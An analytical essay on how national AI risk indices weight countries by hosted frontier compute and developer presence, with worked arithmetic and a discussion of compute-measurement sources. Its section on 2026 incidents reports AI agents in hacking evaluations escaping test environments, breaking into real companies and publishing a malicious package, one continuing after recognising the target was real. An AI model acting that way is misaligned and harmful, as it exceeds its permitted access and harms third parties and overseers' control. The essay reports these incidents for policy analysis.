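# Weighting national AI risk scores by frontier compute and developer presence

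## How existing national AI indices count countries

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score. The *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers 139 economies and groups 78 indicators into 21 sub-pillars, then seven pillars, two sub-indices and one overall index. Several organisations now build similar scores for national AI policy. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) distinguishes indices of AI development and adoption, which mostly combine weighted quantitative indicators into a general score, from indices of AI governance, ethics and democratic values, which rely more on qualitative judgement.

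A governance index can also be about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI causes very large, hard-to-reverse harm. Only a few countries train the most capable models, so the index's makers must decide whether a country that hosts most of that training should count the same as one that hosts none.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common unit for computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who holds a full copy of them can run the model. (The weights in an index are unrelated multipliers.) Weight custody means who holds copies of the model weights and in which country those copies are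 stored.

A country's hosted share is its share of the world's frontier AI activity. It measures where risk originates, which may be far from the people who would be harmed. A host state has a hosted share above zero, while a non-host state has no frontier developer and negligible frontier compute. The oversight score rates from 0 to 100 how well a country's rules and institutions control frontier AI risk, and the oversight gap is 100 minus that score. Legal reach is the extent to which a jurisdiction's law binds developers based elsewhere. A non-host state may have considerable legal reach.

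### Weights on indicators and weights on countries

Index makers decide how much weight each indicator gets in a country's score. If they also publish a figure for a group of countries, they decide how much weight each country gets in that figure. An example with five invented countries shows the difference.

| Country | Hosted share | Oversight score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40 |
| B | 20% | 50 |
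| C | 10% | 70 |
| D | 0% | 80 |
| E | 0% | 30 |

Suppose country A's score of 40 is the equally weighted average of two indicators, 60 for the laws it has passed and 20 for how it enforces them. If the index's makers change their view of what good oversight consists of and count laws three times as heavily as enforcement, A's score rises to (3 × 60 + 20) / 4 = 50.

With A still at 40, the five countries' simple average score for overseeing frontier AI is (40 + 50 + 70 + 80 + 30) / 5 = 54. Weighted by hosted share, the average is 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 45, and D and E drop out because their share is zero. Each country's score is the same in both calculations. Weighting countries is a separate choice from weighting indicators, and a catastrophic-risk index cannot avoid it.

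The same hosted share can also be an indicator within a country's own score, which is easily mistaken for country weighting. If the makers treat hosted share as a score out of 100 for "AI development" and give it a quarter of the total, A rises from 40 to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5, while D falls from 80 to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60, although neither has changed its laws. A world average of the new scores would still count each country once. So there are two things to check in an existing index: how much each country counts in the group figures, and whether hosting raises or lowers a country's own score.

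### One country, one count

The newest of the current assessments is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that dates it to November 2026. For each of 24 countries, the researchers used public evidence to answer 130 yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. An EU regulation that applies directly counts for France, Germany and Italy alike. On each of 22 secondary indicators, they then gave the country the highest of five tiers (S, then A to D) whose written conditions its answers met. Tier A on incident reporting, for instance, requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of authorities receiving or handling a specific incident.

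The Conference deliberately publishes no dimension scores for countries, no country totals and no ranking, and it does not add up or weight the conditions inside an indicator. But its main findings are group figures, which always involve country weights. Six of the 24 countries reach tier S or A on incident reporting, and five of the 24 on controls over deployment. Each country counts equally, as one twenty-fourth of the result. The finding on deployment controls would therefore be the same whether those five countries included every host state in the sample or none of them.

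The shares for whole dimensions pool the results further. The institutions and organization dimension has four indicators, so 24 countries yield 96 results, of which 51% are in tier S or A. Every indicator and every country carries equal weight in that percentage. Equal counting has a stronger effect within the income groups because they differ in size. Egypt, Ethiopia and India make up the whole lower-middle- and low-income group, so each supplies a third of its figures, while each high-income country supplies a thirteenth of its group's figures. The choice of sample also affects the weighting, since countries outside it have zero weight. The Conference chose its 24 countries to cover different stages of development and approaches to governance, taking into account what information was public, and it declines to extend the findings to other countries.

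The second Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries, a far wider sample. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The Center hired one local expert per country and collected more than 68,000 data points, covering November 2023 to September 2025. It groups its indicators under three pillars (AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions) and across five dimensions tied to human rights. Unlike the World Internet Conference, the Center gives each country a total score out of 100.

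The Global Center on AI Governance's launch statement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives an average score of roughly 35, with countries in the Global North averaging 55 and those in the Global South 27. Most of its other findings are counts of countries, such as the 73 of 135 that have adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent. The Center does not explain how it calculates the average. If the 35 is a simple mean, as the counts suggest, each country carries about 0.7% of the weight, and the 39 African countries together carry 29%. The United States scored 53.34, so a score of zero would have lowered the world average by only about 0.4 of a point.

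Equal counting can also sit inside a country's own score, where it is harder to notice. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators, which they sorted into 17 dimensions and four pillars. They average indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and the four pillars into one total, with equal weights at each level. Raw figures such as a number of patents first need a common scale, and the basic formula for it is

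score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

where x is the country's raw figure, μ is the mean over all the countries and σ measures how widely they spread. The result cannot go below 0 or above 100. (Where a few countries dwarf the rest, the researchers repeat the step on successive slices of the data.) A country that matches the mean gets 50. And since μ is a mean of countries, a large host state and a state with no AI industry each supply one fortieth of the yardstick that both are measured against.

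None of the three indices uses hosting to decide how much a country counts. A country index can take hosting into account. For example, the Financial Secrecy Index, which ranks jurisdictions by the financial secrecy they supply, accounts for how much business each one hosts.

### Where compute and developers enter a country's own score

The AGILE Index explicitly counts compute, and having more of it raises a country's score. Its design principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development", and one of its four pillars is AI Development Level. Three indicators in that pillar closely resemble hosted share: the number of large-scale AI systems developed in the country, the number of data centres, and total supercomputing capacity. Zeng and colleagues score each indicator twice, once as a total and once relative to population or GDP, and average the two scores. This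 reduces the advantage of size, so a small country with a few large facilities can score well on these indicators.

Together, these indicators have a nominal weight of about 7.6% of the index, which averages its components equally at each level. The pillar is a quarter of the index and has three dimensions, so each dimension is a twelfth. Large-scale systems are one of four indicators in their dimension, or 1/48 of the index. Data centres and supercomputing are two of three in theirs, or 1/36 each. The researchers rescale dimension scores before averaging them, which can raise or lower an indicator's actual influence.

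The pillar as a whole, which also covers publications, patents and private investment, has a much larger effect. Its scores run from 9.2 to 94.2, and a quarter of that gap is 21 points. Only ten points separate the index's top tier (above 60) from its lowest (below 50). Using AGILE totals as oversight scores would therefore add a bonus for hosting, as happened to country A above when it rose to 47.5. The pillar on governance effectiveness adds a smaller bonus by giving countries points for publishing influential open models and datasets. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so it is at least debatable whether that indicator should raise a country's score in a catastrophic-risk index.

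The World Internet Conference's index defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for training compute, and none of its 130 questions counts chips, data centres or frontier developers. Developers affect a country's result indirectly, through several questions about whether "domestic actors" publish transparency reports, sign safety commitments and report on progress, describe their access controls, release safety-testing records, or document how their AI agents' actions can be traced. A yes to these questions can raise a country's tier but never lower it.

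A country's tier sometimes depends on what its domestic actors have done. Suppose that, on the information disclosure indicator, country D has a disclosure law, official guidance and a regulator that enforces both. Tier A also requires at least one domestic actor that has published a transparency report or made a safety commitment. Without one, D stays in tier B, below the Conference's line for "relatively stable arrangements", despite having the necessary rules. This handicap is limited because the actor need not be a frontier developer, and a bank or telephone company with a responsible-AI report would presumably qualify. Other indicators also offer routes to tier A that don't require such an actor. On deployment controls, for example, a country can qualify through licensing, a power to suspend systems and a record of having used that power.

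*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, February 2025), an offshoot of the AGILE Index, has a closer link to frontier developers. It rated 40 countries on six pillars. None of its indicators measures compute, but one pillar covers planning against existential risk from AI, and 40% of that pillar rests on grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave six companies for their existential-safety strategies. The grades of Anthropic (D+), OpenAI (D−), xAI (F) and Meta (F) count toward the United States, Google DeepMind's D toward the United Kingdom and Zhipu AI's F toward China. The other 60% is for government strategy, for which the researchers found nothing to credit in any of the 40 countries.

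This pillar probably gives points only to countries where a graded company is based, so that even a D scores higher than having no frontier developer. The researchers do not explain how they convert letter grades into points or what they enter for the 37 countries without a graded company, so this reading is uncertain. The pillar on international participation has a similar feature, since one of the ten initiatives it counts is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around the 2024 Seoul summit. Only six of the 40 countries get credit for it.

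It is unclear whether the Global Index on Responsible AI counts compute or the presence of developers. The Global Center on AI Governance mentions no indicator for either in its launch statement, and the index's five dimensions (public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour, and trust and safety) do not suggest one. But the Center gives neither the weights of the index's three pillars nor the contents of the "enabling conditions" pillar, where a measure of infrastructure would most naturally go. If that pillar includes such a measure, the pillar's name suggests that the measure raises a country's score.

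Incidents lower a country's score in the two indices from Zeng's group. The AGILE Index subtracts a country's risk-exposure mark from 100 before averaging it in, on the reasoning that more incidents mean more exposure to risk. That mark makes up half of one pillar, nominally 12.5% of the index, which is more than the three hosting indicators combined. The United States, with 27% of recorded incidents in 2024, can therefore lose part of what it gains for development, although the index also scores incidents relative to GDP. An incident count is a poor proxy for hosted share because it covers AI of every kind, and a country can have many incidents involving systems trained elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's assessment instead treats incidents as occasions for an official response, and a documented response can only raise a country's score.

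## The case for and against weighting countries by what they host

From here on, the figures for the five invented countries are slightly different, so that the set includes a small host state with very weak rules (D) and a non-host state with very good ones (E). The last two columns show the effect of a reform that raises one country's oversight score by ten points.

| Country | Hosted share | Oversight score | Gain in plain average | Gain in share-weighted average |
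|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 15% | 50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 5% | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| E | 0% | 90 | 2 | 0 |

Calculated as before, the plain average of the oversight scores is 54 and the share-weighted average is 43.5. The weighted average is lower because most of the activity is in A, under mediocre rules, and none is in E.

### What the index is for

Whether an index needs country weights depends on its use. A legislator looking for good rules to copy needs to know how well each regime works, and E's score of 90 measures that regardless of how much frontier training E hosts. E hosts none, so multiplying the score by its hosted share would turn the best result in the set into a zero.

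Estimating the world's position requires weights. Equal weights give 54, which is the oversight to expect in a country picked at random. Weighting by frontier activity gives 43.5, which is the oversight to expect for a randomly picked unit of that activity and is closer to what a reader worried about catastrophic risk wants to know.

Weights matter most to someone choosing where to press for reform, such as a foundation with money for one campaign. Ten more points in E change the plain average as much as ten more in A. But no frontier developer is based in E, so unless E's law applies abroad, better rules there don't change how anyone trains a frontier model.

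Reforms also differ in cost. Raising A's score by ten points adds about 4.7 times as much to the weighted average as raising B's by ten, so B is still the better place to spend money if reform there costs less than about a fifth as much as in A. The economist Varian reaches a related result for computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He finds that when reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the fine for a failure should fall on whoever can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply.

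The Tax Justice Network, the campaign group that publishes the Financial Secrecy Index, gives each jurisdiction a secrecy score for its laws and a separate scale weight for its share of the world's financial services to non-residents, then combines the two for the ranking. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that the index includes scale because blacklists of tax havens cover only laws and so miss how much money those laws affect. Panama has more secretive laws than the United Kingdom, for example, but the Tax Justice Network counts the UK as the bigger supplier of secrecy because foreigners use its financial services far more.

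### Whether risk adds up across countries

The share-weighted average assumes that risk grows in proportion to activity, so if A does fourteen times as much frontier work as D under equally good rules, it must produce fourteen times the risk. This would be roughly right if every training run or test carried the same small, independent chance of disaster and the total risk were also small. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, a hundred runs bring a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, close to the 10% that simple addition gives. With a 1 in 100 chance per run, addition gives 100%, but the true figure is 63%.

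Other harms may not be additive. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished shared goods that depend on the sum of all contributions from those that depend on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian illustrates the distinction with the defence of a city. If the builders' combined effort determines the strength of a single wall, the sum matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers cross at its lowest point, only that point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

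The three rules give very different results for the five countries. The share-weighted average, which is a version of the sum, gives 43.5. The weakest-link rule puts the world at 20, D's score. The best-shot rule puts it at 90 if E counts, or 70 if only host states count.

Accidents in training and testing seem to fit the sum best, since more runs mean more chances for something to go wrong. Large-scale misuse of ordinary products, such as automated fraud, seems to fit as well, because harm rises with use. Even for these risks, a proportional weight may understate A's share. If A's developers reach each new level of capability first, the riskiest runs are concentrated in A, and its 70% of the activity could carry more than 70% of the risk.

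Theft of model weights is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected. Similarly, a group that wants help making a pathogen and can choose among developers will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces a table in which the economist Scott Barrett lists disease eradication and securing nuclear materials as weakest-link goods, and both resemble these AI cases. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, similarly said that reckless work at any one developer threatens the employees of all the others. This single remark doesn't show how many other respondents agree.

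A country can be the weakest link only if it has enough capacity to cause the harm. If D's 5% of the world's frontier activity is enough to train or run one dangerous model, D matters as much as A, and a country's weight should depend more on whether it passes that threshold than on its share of activity. In that case, raising A's score from 40 to 50 would leave the world's position at 20, while raising D's from 20 to 30 would raise the world's position to 30. A would become the weakest link only once D's score passed 40.

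The number of host states matters too. Varian shows that adding members tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, though it makes a total-effort system more reliable. Suppose a sixth country starts training frontier models with an oversight score of 60. The share-weighted average would probably rise, but the minimum would stay at 20. If the new country scored 10 instead, the minimum would fall to 10. An index-maker who looked only at averages could miss this risk as frontier development spreads to more countries.

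Technical safety research is the clearest best-shot case. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to keep a model under control, everyone can benefit, provided that other developers adopt it. AI Impacts classed the technical problems of safe superintelligence this way, alongside defence against asteroids, although its analysis assumed that governments would lead development. An oversight score measures this kind of contribution badly. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. The best shot may therefore come from A, despite its score of 40, and E's excellent laws might contribute nothing to it.

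Barrett's table also includes mutual restraint, a category for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts applied it to a government that might seize the benefits of superintelligence for itself, and warned that fear of this could set off a race in which safety comes second. Restraint is much like a weakest-link good among the countries able to break it, which again excludes E and includes D if it has that capacity.

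Varian notes that many real systems mix the three cases, and catastrophic AI risk almost certainly does too. This is a reason to use a share-weighted average to estimate the risk from accidents and volume. It is also a reason to publish the lowest score among capable host states next to that average, because no average can show a weakest link.

### Where the 2026 incidents began

No one has a record of AI catastrophes to test these rules against. The nearest evidence is a set of incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) accessed real computer systems without authorisation. All happened during tests of the models' hacking ability.

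OpenAI disclosed the first on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the breakout until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

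The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real.
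- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment for all three. Meta then disclosed that one of its models, told to hack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed the model internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In early August OpenAI also reported that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the public internet. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports Irregular's explanation that the cases at the three developers had the same cause, and its statement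 that none involved a sophisticated escape. (The Hugging Face attack was a separate matter.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute had its own incident when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which it was testing with the misuse filters switched off. The attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

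American companies had developed every model involved. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, place Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco. Meta is also in California. The evaluators were more spread out. OpenAI was running its own test when its models attacked Hugging Face, the AI Security Institute is British, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* places Irregular in Tel Aviv.

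This pattern gives some support to weighting by hosted share. The incidents involved the most capable models, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes as mostly built in the United States and China. Rules in the developers' home country were also an obvious way to catch such problems. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but KQED notes that it covers only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A similar gap in the law of a country with no developers or evaluators would have made no difference.

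These incidents offer limited support because they are only the ones that organisations found and chose to publish. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The lack of a Chinese case may reflect less searching or less disclosure. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and what leads a model to break into a company during a hacking test may be a poor guide to what would cause a catastrophe.

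Irregular's role also counts against simple addition. One misconfiguration affected three developers, so their cases are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the same danger in AI infrastructure, where dependence on a few very large providers could spread a governance failure to many systems at once. Israel would carry little weight in any index based on frontier training, yet an Israeli rule requiring testing firms to check that their environments were sealed might have prevented the cases at all three developers.

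The British incident shows another limit of counting only training. Developers in the United States had trained the models, but a British body was running the agents when they acted. A model can cause harm wherever someone runs it, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce such images, but a user may generate them anywhere the model is available. An index-maker therefore has reason to count both where developers train models and where large numbers of copies run. On that basis, a country that trained no models but ran a large fleet of A's models would be a host state.

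### Fairness, lax states and relocation

Counting each country once follows the principle that states are equal in international law, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. An index that gives A fourteen times D's weight, and E none, can seem to restate who already holds power. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it has already tended to leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

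Unlike a vote, however, an index weight gives A no say over any country's rules. Its main effect is to make A's failings count for more. In the plain average, the other four countries' scores dilute A's 40, whereas in the weighted average A's score largely determines the result. This fits the view of Blomquist and colleagues that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states.

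The equality objection does rule out reading the weighted figure of 43.5 as a measure of how well countries protect their own residents, because hosted share concerns where risk originates. E's zero weight does not mean that its people are safe or that their safety is unimportant. Schwab and colleagues stress that these models pose risks worldwide. An index of protection would need different weights, probably based on population.

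Host states could object that weighting penalises success, since A attracts scrutiny just for having built an industry. But the industry's size does not in itself count against A in a weighted average. If A's oversight score rose to 90, the share-weighted average would rise to 78.5, well above the plain average of 64, because of A's size. The Tax Justice Network similarly holds that, in finance, a large scale weight is neither good nor bad but brings more responsibility.

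The complaint is stronger against a ranking. Suppose the index ranks countries by hosted share multiplied by oversight gap (100 minus the oversight score). Country A, with an excellent score of 90, would contribute 0.70 × 10 = 7, while country D, with a score of 20, would contribute 0.05 × 80 = 4. A would rank as worse than D despite having much better rules. The Financial Secrecy Index avoids this by weighting laws much more heavily than volume, so a country with robust laws ranks at the harmless end however much business it hosts. Any index meant to rank countries will need a similar correction.

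Small host states raise the opposite problem. D has the worst rules of the five, but raising its score from 20 to a perfect 100 would add only 4 points to the weighted average, while raising A's score by 6 points would add 4.2. D's government could fairly conclude that no one is paying attention to its rules.

For harms that add up, D's low weight is appropriate because D contributes little to the total. For weakest-link harms it is a serious error, and the Financial Secrecy Index offers a partial remedy. In the 2022 edition, Anguilla had a secrecy score of 75 and a scale weight of 0.01%, while the Netherlands had a score of 65 and a scale weight of 0.87%. If risk were strictly proportional to both figures, the Netherlands would supply about 75 times as much secrecy risk as Anguilla. The index instead assigned the Netherlands 1.6% of the world total and Anguilla 0.59%, a ratio of less than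 three. It compresses differences in scale so heavily that a small jurisdiction with bad laws remains visible. The Tax Justice Network, which publishes the index, holds that every jurisdiction is responsible for reducing secrecy, "big or small".

Weights based on today's shares can also go out of date, because activity moves. Barrett counts the reflagging of ships among his weakest-link problems: if one state tightens its rules, owners can register their ships in a laxer one. AI developers could do something similar, and some parts of their work are easier to move than others. A data centre takes a long time to build, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already given testing work to a firm in Tel Aviv. (Nothing suggests that they chose it for Israel's laws. Globes, citing CNBC, describes Irregular as one of few organisations able to do such testing.)

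Suppose A raises its oversight score from 40 to 60. If no activity moves, the weighted average rises from 43.5 to 57.5. If 20 percentage points of the world's frontier activity move from A to D, the weighted average rises only to 49.5. Each further point that moves lowers the average by another 0.4, so by this measure the reform would do net harm if more than 35 points moved, which is half of what A hosted. The plain average would be 58 in every case.

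Relocation is therefore a reason to weight by share and to update the shares often (the Tax Justice Network updates its own once a year). But it makes current shares a poor guide to where reform matters most. A ten-point change in D's score moves the weighted average by only half a point today, but would move it by 2.5 points after the activity relocates to D. If D's original 5% was too little to train or run a dangerous model, the move could also create a new weak link. An index-maker who expects relocation should watch D before the activity moves there.

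## Measuring the compute and frontier training a country hosts

The calculations so far took each country's hosted share as given. An index-maker has to estimate this share for real countries, because no public register records where the world's AI chips are or who uses them. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, or from writers who reuse its data. These estimates measure four quantities that are easy to confuse: the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own, the compute that frontier developers use, and the compute that goes into frontier training runs.

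### What an H100-equivalent measures

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but low-precision, by the H100's. On this basis, Epoch AI counts 300,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about 680,000 H100-equivalents, while its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 of the older A100s as 126.

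Converting chip counts to computing power greatly reduces China's share. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that since 2022 China has acquired about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total computing power, partly because it depends more on slower chips.

Simple counts of servers or data centres are worse measures. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, counts 21.2 million installed servers in China and 33.4 million in the United States, but presumably most of them do ordinary computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that just 86 sites worldwide hold 44% of all AI compute. The number of data centres, which the AGILE Index uses, is therefore a weak guide to a country's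 share of hosted compute.

The H100-equivalent is also flawed because it measures peak speed and leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of the peak capacity, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

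A country with few Blackwell chips therefore probably has a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than its H100-equivalents suggest. China may be one such country. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, but only by rated speed, which may not match real performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. For now, H100-equivalents remain a better choice than the new index, mainly because nearly all the national figures use them. The index was also well off when Epoch AI checked it against a real model (Kimi K3), with one of the newest Nvidia chips delivering about half the predicted output.

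### Chips located in a country

The most complete estimate of where AI compute is located is Epoch AI's chip-import explorer, released in October 2026. It shows that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries. The method relies on customs records. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 notes, so researchers can track shipments from there and add an estimate of domestic production.

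The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the explorer's yearly figures. These figures count chips on arrival, so they do not show whether anyone has installed them, and a chip that later leaves the country unrecorded may still count there.

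For its older cluster dataset, Epoch AI searches public sources for individual clusters (large groups of connected chips) and adds up their performance by country. As of May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in the dataset and China had 15%. The dataset lists more than 500 clusters, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced it, estimates that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. The national shares therefore come from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

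The cluster data also include unbuilt projects, each rated for certainty. Users who count these as existing compute can greatly overstate a country's total. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, ranked the United Arab Emirates second worldwide, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents on about 188,000 chips. That would make each chip about 120 times as fast as an H100, so the total almost certainly includes planned campuses.

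Epoch AI's data-centre explorer, which uses satellite images and building permits, covers 44% of the world's compute, far more than the cluster data did. That is still too little to estimate national shares, because the rest may be distributed quite differently across countries. The explorer is better suited to checking whether a particular country has a very large site.

### Chips owned by a country's companies

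Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It starts from estimates of total chip sales and divides them among owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

This 71% is close to the 72% in the import data largely by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 71% includes chips that the five companies keep abroad and leaves out chips that belong to other American owners, such as xAI. The 72% includes chips in the United States that belong to foreign companies.

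For smaller countries, counting AI activity by ownership can give a very different result from counting it by location. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine of them, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

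The choice of unit also affects ownership figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's ownership data measured in gigawatts of power. The share looks much smaller in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that publicly documented smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. That implies China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million, or 6% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. The two shares may not cover exactly the same chips, but inefficient hardware would produce a gap in this direction because it draws more power for the same work.

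### Compute used by frontier developers

Most frontier developers rent their chips, so who owns chips is a poor guide to who trains and runs the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether for research, training or running models. It describes these figures as more tentative than Epoch AI's standard data.

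The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which the author converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips it probably used. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gave a similar result. For Anthropic, the author estimates at least one million H100-equivalents, based mainly on an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000.

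Turning these numbers into shares requires a world total, which is also uncertain. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two, which puts OpenAI's share at 11% or 14% respectively. On the same assumptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's operational compute.

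Google and Meta together own about a third of all AI compute, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers or to recommend videos and advertisements. The author guesses that their frontier laboratories use roughly half of it, or about 15% of the world total. Altogether, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

This is a problem for any index that uses the chips located in a country to measure frontier activity, since more than half of the chips it counts may be used for something else. National shares would be unaffected if every country used the same fraction of its chips for other work. But a country whose chips mostly run shopping recommendations would get too much weight, and one whose chips are mostly used by frontier laboratories would get too little. The problem may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the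 rest of the industry. The author calculates that if the two began with 20% of the world's compute and theirs grew a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years.

There is no equivalent breakdown by country. None of the five developers is Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of the compute Chinese developers use.

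### Compute spent on frontier training runs

The narrowest measure counts only the operations used to train leading models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, calculates it from Epoch AI's database of notable models. He adds up the estimated training compute of each year's models and assigns it to the countries of the organisations that made them. In data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it, whereas other countries have 18% of compute in the import data.

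Counting models instead of operations would change countries' weights again. MUFG, also using Epoch AI's data, lists 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom. China has about a third of these models, more than three times its share of compute in the import data. A small model counts as much as an enormous one, so the count is a poor weight for catastrophic risk.

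Poleg can include only models with a numerical estimate of training compute. Epoch AI notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025, so many of the largest recent runs may be missing. The database also records where an organisation is based, which may not be where its chips are.

Models credited to several countries need a rule for counting their compute. Poleg splits it equally, which at least avoids counting it twice. Suppose developers in country A use 90 units of the world's training compute, and a joint laboratory of A and E uses the remaining 10, all of it in A's data centres. An equal split gives E 5% of the world total and counts it as a host state, although no training happened there. Crediting both countries in full would be worse, because the total would rise to 110 units and E's share to 9%.

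An index-maker should use the location of a training run when it is known. When it isn't, an equal split is acceptable for large host states, but it shouldn't be the only reason a country gets a hosted share above zero.

### How much the choice matters

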